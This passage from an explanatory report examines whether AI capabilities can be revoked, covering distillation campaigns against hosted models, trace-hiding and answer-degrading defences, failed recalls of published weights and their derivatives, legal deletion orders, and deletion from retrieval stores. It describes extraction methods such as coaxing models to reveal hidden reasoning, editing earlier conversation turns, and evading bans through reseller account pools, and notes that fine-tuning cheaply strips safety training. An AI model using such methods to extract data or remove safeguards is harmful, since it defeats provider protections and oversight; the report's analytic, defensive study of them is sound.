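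The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so any one of them may not have looked unusual. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of accounts were sending the same narrow kind of prompt. It says it linked the campaigns to the three companies with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and reports from other firms, but it did not publish that evidence.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that already has millions of answers from an older model evidently still wants answers from a better one, so losing access is a setback.

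Banning accounts doesn't reliably cut off that access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the three companies reached it through resellers with large pools of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place, so the company behind it kept using Claude.

In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai alongside the three companies on Anthropic's list, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce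 rejected the accusations on 9 September, arguing that they had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

The agencies claim that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model", but they don't say when or how much. The public could use Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June, before Anthropic took it offline for 19 days, and again from 1 July. Kimi K3's technical report dates from July 2026 and is cited in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the American company Cognition's announcement of a coding model built on Kimi K3. If the claim is right and the data went into the version that report describes, Moonshot collected any data it took directly from the model in the three days before the suspension, in the first weeks after it ended, or both. The suspension came too late to stop any collection in June and only postponed any collection in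 July. Moonshot could also have used other people's saved logs, some of which were circulating while the model was offline, though nothing public connects Moonshot to them.

The agencies are careless with dates elsewhere in the advisory, so there is reason to be cautious about this claim too. They state that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so GPT-5 data could at most have gone into a later version. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anybody to use.

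On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign to collect its models' reasoning traces, which it hides from users, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators got the models to reproduce hidden reasoning as visible text, without breaking into OpenAI's systems, through a flaw that OpenAI has since fixed. Johnson (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI noticed a small amount of activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it says it had fully stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but gave no technical evidence for this. The operators had almost four weeks to collect traces, and OpenAI can't take those traces back.

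### What the provider shows

Providers can leave the model available but make its answers less useful for training. The most common way is to hide the reasoning trace and show the user a short summary instead.

Anthropic tested how much this matters. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's October announcement, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. A student trained on summarised traces solved 71.8%. The difference is 8.6 percentage points, but 许's report doesn't give the student's score before training, and the meaning of the result depends heavily on that number. Two invented starting scores show how much:

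| Score before training (assumed) | Gain with full traces | Gain with summaries | Share of the gain that hiding traces removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 21% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 83% |

The summaries gave an initially weak student most of what it could learn, but hiding the traces prevented nearly all of the improvement in a student that was already strong.

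*CoT-Proxy*, a November study by Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), does give starting scores. It tested whether a student needs the teacher's reasoning. The researchers trained students on records of the teacher's actions, with the place for reasoning left empty, and added a second term to the loss to keep each student close to its own earlier outputs. When the researchers later let the students reason before acting, the students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher.

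Kopiczko and colleagues first used an open model as the teacher. Training on its actions alone raised the small model Qwen3-4B from 7% to 18% on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and the larger Qwen3-32B from 12% to 25%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised Qwen3-4B to 35%. They then used a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with only its visible outputs and the reasoning summaries that its API returns. On AppWorld, this took Qwen3-4B from 7% to 48%. On SWE-bench Verified, where it had solved only 3% of the problems before training, it now solved 28%.

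A student model can therefore learn a great deal from what a provider shows paying customers. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, since exact traces might have improved Qwen3-4B even more, but they make it unlikely that hiding traces will stop distillation on this kind of task. At 28%, Qwen3-4B is still weak at programming and is not a substitute for its teacher.

OpenAI reported in November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, that models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than models trained on summaries in its own tests on coding and defensive security. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, highlights the main result, which is that OpenAI's internal attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei, who writes about software, dislikes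 the trend towards hiding traces because customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and because the trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it leaves honest users with less warning.

### Altering the answers

Hiding the trace is one of several defences that Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared under the same conditions. A teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 questions on maths, programming and general topics. Jiang applied each defence to the stored answers, trained a fresh copy of the same student on the result, and tested it. The nine set-ups fell into three groups:

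- Paraphrasing, at three strengths: another model rewrote the answers.
- Poisoning: the teacher replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones.
- Throttling: the defence either cut answers off at one of two lengths or removed the reasoning and left only the final result.

Only removing the reasoning from the answers made a large difference. The student trained on undefended answers scored 67.8% on 500 competition maths problems, and removing the reasoning cut that to 31.4%. After the heaviest paraphrasing, the student scored 69.4%. With 30% of the answers poisoned, its rating for open-ended conversation fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, and its maths and programming scores barely moved. Removing the reasoning left programming ability intact. A finished program contains most of the steps that a learner needs, which a bare maths answer such as "42" leaves out.

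The maths result doesn't clearly show that the defence succeeded, because Jiang compares each student with the student trained on undefended answers. Revocation should be judged against the never-had baseline, meaning the student before any distillation. In 2024 the Qwen team reported that this same student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 75.5% on the larger collection that Jiang's maths problems come from. The two tests aren't identical, but if the scores are roughly comparable, training on bare answers made the student slightly worse at maths than it was before, even with no defence. A distiller who tested the student would notice this and could leave out the maths answers.

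Programming is a clearer case. The Qwen team reported that the student model, before this training, scored 84.8% on an easier version of Jiang's programming test. After training on undefended answers, the student scored 91.5% on the harder version, so it had apparently learned something, and none of the nine set-ups prevented this. Jiang tested only the simplest kind of distiller, who asks each question once and trains on every answer. A distiller who filters out wrong answers should do better. But the student and teacher came from the same family of models, which may have made the copying easier.

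NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. If paraphrasing and occasional errors have as little effect as they did in Jiang's tests, the changes would have to be large, and large changes do more harm to honest customers suspected by mistake. Anthropic adopted something similar when it launched Fable 5. Willison (2026) quotes the company's plan to make the model less effective, without telling the user, on certain requests connected with building competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Openly announced measures already covered distillation attempts.

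A more targeted approach is to rewrite the reasoning traces so that they are still useful to a reader but less useful for training a student model. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) studied this and watermarking in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. Watermarking plants a pattern in the answers that later shows up in any student trained on them. This could help a provider prove where a student came from, but it doesn't disable the student.

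Anthropic defends its models by restricting access to reasoning traces, running classifiers and banning accounts. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. New API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, which distillers had done to extract hidden reasoning. The same source adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and now charges for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. By turning distillers away, Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. It also warned that distillers will move to less protected models unless other providers do the same.

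The 90% to 99% figure may leave out some copying. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as counting "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which can include only the extraction that Anthropic detects. A distiller who gave up on reasoning traces and trained on visible actions, as Kopiczko and colleagues did, might add very little to that count.

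### The dispute over how much distillation contributes

The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement". Lambert, responding to Anthropic's February account, would not call it a crucial factor even in the later stages of these companies' training, where distillation helps most. Cutting off access would set the companies back badly if the agencies are right, but if Lambert is right, they would only lose a useful source of data.

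*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the best case for a large effect. It compares Lambert's estimate of at least 150 billion tokens with the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion for an important part of DeepSeek-R1's training, in which the model learned to imitate examples of good answers. The report also argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to such trouble without some benefit. Finally, China has fewer firms selling expert-written training data than the United States, so its AI developers need another source more.

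Lambert accepts that the larger campaigns collected enough data to matter. Olmo 3, an open model his institute built, used 20 billion tokens of example answers of the kind that can be collected this way, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. He is less sure how much the data helps, and thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on a new model. Gains vary widely between skills, and training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes a model worse for reasons nobody predicted. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model must generate its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing, and answers from another company's model can't replace them.

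CNAS partly answers this last point by noting that a distiller can use the teacher to grade the student's attempts. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had done this, because grading during a training run needs a steady connection and the traffic was spread over so many accounts.

The argument that companies wouldn't bother with distillation unless it paid off shows only that they expect the benefit to exceed the price, which is low compared with the cost of training a frontier model. They would have reason to pay that price even if distillation were a useful supplement rather than indispensable. The agencies' inference from the scale of the campaigns has the same weakness. Lambert's judgement dates from February, before the Fable 5 data and the July campaign against OpenAI. He also wrote that the role of distillation keeps changing, and that Claude had become a more valuable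 teacher model for agents than its earlier versions were.

Settling the matter would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it to supply the never-had baseline. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much, because the results have more than one plausible explanation. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles. This could be because distillers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or because the companies spent their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

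Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that it can be unclear whether one model was distilled from another. A developer might use GPT to produce training examples for a small model that converts documents into clean text, use the small model to prepare a huge collection of documents, and then train a new model on the collection. It is unclear whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT. Lambert also objects to the phrase "distillation attack", because nearly every developer distils and the abuse lies in using fake identities and tricking models into revealing hidden text. As evidence that distillation is common, he quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" in court when asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

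Public evidence shows that distillation can transfer particular skills and sometimes produces large gains, such as the rise from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody has measured what share of any Chinese company's overall ability came from distillation, so the facts the agencies have published don't justify the word "core". Lambert also relays the investor Kevin Xu's suggestion that cutting these companies off could backfire in the long run by forcing them to learn the techniques they would need to take the lead.

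### What a ban comes too late to stop

A ban works best against a distiller who still needs the teacher. A student that learns from a teacher's grades needs a new grade for each new attempt, so its training stalls when the account closes, unless the distiller has already trained its own grader. A distiller who has chosen questions but collected few answers also still needs the teacher. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and an effective ban then could have denied MiniMax the rest of the data.

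The provider of a hosted model can't take back answers that the distiller has already stored. Suppose a company holds 200 billion tokens of Claude's output and adds 10 billion a month. A defence that stops 99% of further collection reduces the monthly addition to 0.1 billion, but the company keeps the 200 billion. It can train a student on them a year later, and a second student after that, starting from a better base model each time. The stored answers do become outdated, because they include nothing from newer teachers.

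Once trained, a student model no longer needs the teacher's answers, and it can teach other models. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model without access to the American original. Developers elsewhere can build on the student too. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, which raised its score on Cognition's own programming test from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, some of this American product's coding ability comes from answers that Moonshot took from Fable 5. Anthropic could ban every account Moonshot has used without affecting SWE-2.

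## Recalling published weights and enforcing deletion orders

Moonshot couldn't switch off SWE-2 either, because Cognition built it from Kimi K3's weights. Many developers publish weights, usually on Hugging Face, so that other people can build on them. A developer who regrets it can delete the download page.

Deleting the page that hosts a model's weights stops new downloads from that address. It also breaks programs that download the weights from there at startup, unless they saved a copy on an earlier run. People who already have the files can keep using them, even offline, unless the developer locked the weights to a key before release.

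The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that developers who publish a model's weights give up the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, AISI writes, "Once open weight models are released, these options are lost permanently." AISI also counts the permanence as a benefit, because users get a model that no provider can change or retire. The researchers who lost access to Codex in 2023 could have repeated their experiments if OpenAI had published its weights.

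### Removals from 2023 to 2026

On 24 February 2023, Meta began offering LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan a week later. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central host to complain to.

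Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, where Meta could file takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) alleged that all or most of the forks of one GitHub repository (copies that other users make of a project) infringed its rights as much as the original did. GitHub took down the entire network of 403 repositories, but this didn't affect the copies on BitTorrent or on people's disks. In June, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained that the leak had made LLaMA available "to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Senator Hawley's office, 2023, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*).

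Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, but it made little difference. Its researchers published the language model on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the files and uploaded them again. In April 2026, emsi's *WizardLM 2* still offered the original version in compressed form. The researchers had announced three sizes of the model but posted only two, so Microsoft could still withhold only the third.

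The deletion did make it harder for users to trust the remaining copies. The uploader gobean kept a copy from release day and called it the only set of weights they trusted to match the original. With the official page gone, newcomers have to take a stranger's word that nobody has altered the files.

Some users didn't need their own copy of WizardLM-2, because OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, had launched it just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reported results from the kind of test Microsoft had skipped, and invited readers to try the model.

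At the end of August 2024, the New York company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, from Hugging Face. The model had been public for almost two years. Its training data came from LAION, a collection of image links in which Stanford researchers had found child abuse images. The researcher David Thiel had called for developers to withdraw "tainted models" that could still produce such images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway said the removal was a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised the possibility of another reason in its title, and noted that the model-sharing site Civitai had also hosted the model.

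By 7 September a volunteer account had a copy on the same site under the model's own name. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, a listing stored in November 2025, showed 2.36 million downloads for that copy. The figure counts downloads rather than people, and an automated system may fetch the same file many times, but it suggests the model was still easy to find. In July 2025, when the user aki0327 asked in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* why the old page showed an error, a reply gave the address of the copy.

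An earlier attempt to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 had also failed. Stability AI, which had funded the model, asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that the site flagged the page as disputed while it waited for a formal request, and that Stability AI then changed its mind. A host that receives such a demand may not know who has the right to make it.

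Newer free models had overtaken Stable Diffusion 1.5 for most purposes. ZXC172, in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, another copy that was online in July 2026, calls it several generations out of date. An artist would lose very little without it. Thiel's concern was different, because the model's makers had filtered it only lightly, and a better but more restricted model would not replace it for someone who wants fewer restrictions.

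The largest removal came in May 2025, when Civitai, under pressure from payment processors and new laws, banned models made to depict real people. Users had made sexual images without consent using many of these models. Before the ban, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, had counted nearly 35,000 such models, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads. That is an average of about 430 each, so a typical model had probably been copied to hundreds of disks before Civitai removed it.

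Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. It had told uploaders they would get a short time to prepare, and volunteers used the notice to organise an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face under meaningless names, so a search for the person depicted would not find them. Users needed a separate index, which the archivists also ran. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that Hugging Face executives had condemned deepfake pornography a year earlier.

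Microsoft has since withdrawn two more models with much the same result. It released VibeVoice-TTS, which generates spoken conversations of up to 90 minutes, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) announced in *VibeVoice* that it had removed the code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It also deleted the largest version from Hugging Face, though its page still links to a smaller one. A user had saved the large version a day earlier, and *vibevoice-models*, a mirror from 2026, traces its files to that copy. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, converted to work with a widely used software library, was also available by August 2026.

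According to the mirror's page, Microsoft's safeguards are part of the weights and survive in the copy. The page lists a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests. The disclaimer and watermark might survive if the model learned to produce them in training, but the log can't. Recording requests requires a separate program, and whoever runs the copy chooses which programs run with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls safety tools of this kind trivial for users to disable.

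Mage-Flow, a small image generator, is the most recent of these cases. Microsoft published it on 22 July 2026, according to KOCPC's *Microsoft open source Mage-Flow image model* (2026), and removed it around the end of the month. By 26 July, Comfy-Org had repackaged the files as *Mage-Flow* for ComfyUI, a popular program for making images. M-vdBerg later posted an unmodified copy, also titled *Mage-Flow*, with checksums, which show whether a file has changed. To use this copy, a programmer replaces Microsoft's address with M-vdBerg's in one line of code.

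Microsoft would find it harder than Meta did to force such copies offline. Meta could call copies of LLaMA infringing because it had released the model under a restrictive licence, whereas Microsoft released Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it. M-vdBerg offers to delete the mirror if a rights holder asks, but the offer is voluntary and covers only that copy.

### Derivatives

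Copies are only part of what survives. People also make derivatives, new models built from the published weights, and most of these no longer need the original:

| Derivative | What its file contains | What happens when the original's page closes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | A full set of weights, changed by more training | It keeps working |
| Quantisation | A full set of weights, stored less precisely to save memory | It keeps working |
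| Merge | A full set of weights, combined from two or more models | It keeps working |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights to apply to the original | It works only for users who have the original or can find a copy |

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Thirteen quantisations and five fine-tunes came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 models all descended from two of those fine-tunes. Some families in the data were nearly 40 generations deep.

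These counts are too low, because Laufer and colleagues could include only the links that uploaders had declared. A model that a company fine-tunes and keeps on its own servers doesn't appear. Even so, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small language models.

People use the derivatives heavily. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) broke down Hugging Face downloads by how each model was made. Fine-tunes received 21% of the downloads, models given further general training 16%, and quantisations 4%, for a total of 41%. These downloads could continue even if all the original models' pages closed.

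For the same reason, correcting the original model doesn't correct its derivatives. Suppose the original weights are W and someone's fine-tuning changes them by D, so the derivative is W + D. If the developer finds a fault and publishes corrected weights, W + F, the derivative is still W + D. Its owner could repeat the fine-tuning starting from W + F, or try adding the correction directly to get W + D + F, which may not work because F was designed for a model without D. Either way, the owner has to hear about the fault, care about it and do the work. If IBM replaced Granite 3.1 with a corrected version, it would fix one model out of 147.

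A fine-tuned model tends to inherit its parent's weaknesses because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, but a weakness that first appears in the child can't pass back to the parent, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explains. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) followed one model whose file format can let hidden commands run when a program opens it. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models and used it in 82 Spaces, small apps that run on Hugging Face. The original had a security warning attached, but most of the variants had not been scanned. Several of the scanned variants triggered their own warnings.

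*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that fine-tuning with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove a model's safety training, so fine-tuned versions of a model that passed its safety evaluation may fail it. A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can notice this and close the account, but a publisher of open weights can do neither.

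Anyone who wanted to recall a model and all its derivatives would first have to find them. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), developers name undocumented base models and scattered registries as the worst obstacles to tracing where a model came from. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. In 15% of some 320,000 parent-child links, the derived model had a different licence from its parent, usually a looser one, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. Someone who downloads such a model in good faith may never learn that a restriction existed, let alone that the original developer has revoked its permission.

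### What the law can reach

A developer who merely regrets a release can only ask other people to delete their copies. A government can order it, though the order still needs an addressee. Three legal measures show how far this has gone:

| Measure | Who must act | Derivatives | How officials check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | The model's provider | Only if whoever modified the model counts as a provider too | Documents, talks and tests of the model |
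| Deletion orders of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The company named in the order | The company's own models built with the data | Sworn statements and compliance reports |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer of a very large model | Only those the developer controls | A written safety plan and yearly outside audits |

Article 93 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a power to recall published weights. Under it, the European Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). It may also request milder steps, such as measures to reduce a risk that the Commission's own tests have revealed. The Commission's AI Office can negotiate with the provider before any request is made, and if the provider offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding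 and close the matter.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it is likely to order recalls only in serious cases, after talks have failed, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including many of the open models with the largest families, generally have until August 2027 to comply.

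It isn't clear what "recall" would mean for weights. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the word only for AI systems, meaning finished products, as "any measure aiming to achieve the return to the provider" or to disable the product. A user can't return weights in this sense, because sending back a file leaves the original copy in place. A measure can also meet this definition by having the right aim, even if it fails. If the Commission applied the definition to published weights by analogy, a provider could perhaps comply by deleting its page, asking the large hosts to do the same and warning known users.

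Article 93 mostly doesn't cover people who hold copies. The Act uses the term "making available on the market", which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines as supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company selling access to a recalled model may meet that definition, but a volunteer such as M-vdBerg probably doesn't. In any case, Article 93 applies to providers, not to everyone who passes a model on.

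Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that this depends on how much they change the model and how much control they have over the result. EOC's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* points to guidelines on this question, which also exempt some open-source providers from certain duties. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. Hardly any fine-tunes on Hugging Face come near that, so if the original were recalled, their makers would have no duty under Article 93.

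To check compliance, the Commission can use its AI Act powers to demand documents (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 91*) and test a model, if necessary with outside experts and access to the source code (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 92*). This should work well for a hosted model, where the Commission has to check whether the provider has switched it off, as Anthropic did within hours of the export order in June 2026. For published weights, the same powers could confirm that the official page is gone, but would not identify everyone who has the files.

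The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, has ordered companies to destroy models, but only models they had kept for themselves. Everalbum had misled users of its photo storage app about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required the company to delete those photos and any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with the data, and to confirm the deletion under oath. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms and paid a $1.5 million penalty for collecting children's data through its weight-loss app Kurbo without their parents' consent.

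The phrase "in whole or in part" extends the deletion order to derived models. If a company trained one model on forbidden photos and then fine-tuned it into ten products, it would have to delete all ten. But the order binds only the company it names and those acting with it. If Everalbum had published its weights, strangers would not have had to delete the derivatives they made, even though the phrase would have described them.

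The Rite Aid order of December 2023 went further. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition to pick out suspected shoplifters and had wrongly flagged many customers. Outside vendors had supplied the systems, so deleting Rite Aid's own files would not have been enough. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and anything developed from them, and to tell third parties that had received the images to do the same. Rite Aid could do that because it knew who its vendors were, but a developer has no way to contact people who downloaded its model anonymously.

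These orders also depend heavily on the company's honesty. A false sworn statement is a crime, and a company that breaks an FTC order risks large penalties, so an established firm has a strong reason to comply. Even so, an outsider can't easily prove that no backup remains on an employee's disk.

California's SB 1047 would have made developers prepare for a recall before they began training a model. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, as well as the model and all derivatives that the developer controlled. An earlier draft also covered models and derivatives outside the developer's control. Developers of open models objected that they could not promise to stop copies on other people's computers, and Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, narrowed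 the clause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The final wording was realistic, but it let a developer meet the shutdown duty for a published model by turning off its own servers. A less noticed clause might also have covered copies in rented data centres, because it required companies that rent out very large amounts of computing to be able to shut down models their customers were running.

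### The case for recalling weights anyway

The best argument for a recall is that most people don't go to much trouble to get a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can roll back every copy of a model, but that removal by the big hosts is still "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is a long way from offering the result to everyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the distribution platforms and the companies that run the models as the main controls left after release.

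Civitai's ban is the best evidence for this view. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* described it as a serious setback for people making sexual images without consent. 404 Media later found about a tenth of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The archivists were still uploading, and they may well have saved the most popular models first, so the loss to users was smaller than nine tenths. But a casual visitor to Civitai could no longer type in a celebrity's name and download a model. They would first have had to learn that the archive existed.

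Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best evidence against the idea that withdrawing published weights revokes a capability. Runway closed only its own page, and Hugging Face went on serving the same weights under the old name from another account. Finding them took one question on a forum. Recovery was harder for the models removed from Civitai because the host itself had decided to get rid of that category. People archiving those models had to hide the copies they uploaded elsewhere.

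Hosts could do more to block copies of banned models. Identical files have the same checksum, so a website can recognise an exact copy as soon as somebody uploads it. The Civitai archive lets users look up deleted models by checksum, and a host could use the same checksums to block them. Changing a single weight or quantising the model defeats this check. Methods that use a model's behaviour to infer which model it was derived from are harder to evade, but they are still at the research stage, and a host would have to run them on a great many files.

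Hugging Face has so far acted case by case. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the site removed an altered version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that the version's maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Other altered models from the same maker stayed up. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. Taking down one altered model does little while the original and the tools for altering it remain available.

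Large companies are easier to bind, but they don't have to act just because a developer changes its mind. GitHub acted on Meta's notice because Meta made a copyright claim. OctoAI faced no such claim and kept promoting WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it. A legal order would probably have changed OctoAI's behaviour, since a company with customers and assets has a lot to lose.

The effect of such an order depends partly on the model's size. Mage-Flow needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, which an expensive gaming computer has, so its users can run it without any company's help. The larger WizardLM-2 needs roughly 80 gigabytes even in compressed form, more than most people have at home, so many of its users would have to rent a machine or pay a service like OctoAI. If a regulator could make those companies stop running a recalled model, these users would lose access to it even if the weights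 were still free to download, but a firm with its own servers could keep running it.

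## Deleting documents from a retrieval store

The operator of a retrieval store usually knows where its documents are, whereas nobody can find every copy of a published model. Suppose the company that sorts complaints keeps manuals and internal memos in a store, and one memo attributes failures of its X200 heater to the thermostat. A model connected to the store can retrieve the memo and give a customer that explanation. After the company deletes the memo, the model can't look it up, but it may still give the same answer if the text survives somewhere else or if the model learned the cause in training.

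### From document to answer

Most retrieval systems work in five steps:

1. A program splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. An encoder, which is a small model of its own, turns each passage into a vector. This is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A database stores the vectors in an index that makes it quick to find the ones closest to any new vector.
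4. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the database returns the closest passages, perhaps five of them.
5. The program puts those passages into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

Each stage can leave copies that the operator has to delete separately:

| Stage | What the operator should delete | Where the text can survive |
|---|---|---|
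| Storage | The file and every passage cut from it | Backups and copies in other folders |
| Vectors | The vector of each passage | Older versions of the index |
| Search | The entries that let a search find the passages | Saved search results |
| Model's input | Conversation histories that contain the passages | Logs and an agent's memory |
| Answer | Saved answers and summaries that repeat the memo | Customers' own records, and models fine-tuned on the answers |

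Researchers have shown that a program can often reconstruct much of the text from a leftover vector, even though people can't read the vector itself. The memo also comes back if the company restores its store from last month's backup, unless somebody deletes it again.

Text is hardest to remove once it reaches a model's weights. Since April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on individual Copilot subscribers' prompts, Copilot's answers and the surrounding code unless the subscribers opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Business customers are exempt. If a subscriber's assistant read a document before the document's owner deleted it, parts of the text could end up in a later model.

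The databases themselves seem to delete reliably. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) ran 270 trials on five widely used vector databases and search libraries. In each trial they found a question that returned a particular record first, deleted that record and asked the question again. The deleted record never appeared in the top 40 results.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues argue that deleted records keep influencing searches. Many vector databases link each vector to its near neighbours, and a search follows these links to find the vectors nearest the question. Deleting a record doesn't necessarily restore the links that would have existed without it. They report that the average position of the top five results moved by 0.152 after they deleted the first result, but by only 0.041 after they deleted a similar record from outside the top five.

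This evidence is weak. Deleting the first result always changes the top five, because another record moves up to fill the gap. The shift was exactly as large after the researchers rebuilt the whole index without the record, which removed all the old links. A database that had never held the record would presumably give the same results as the rebuilt one.

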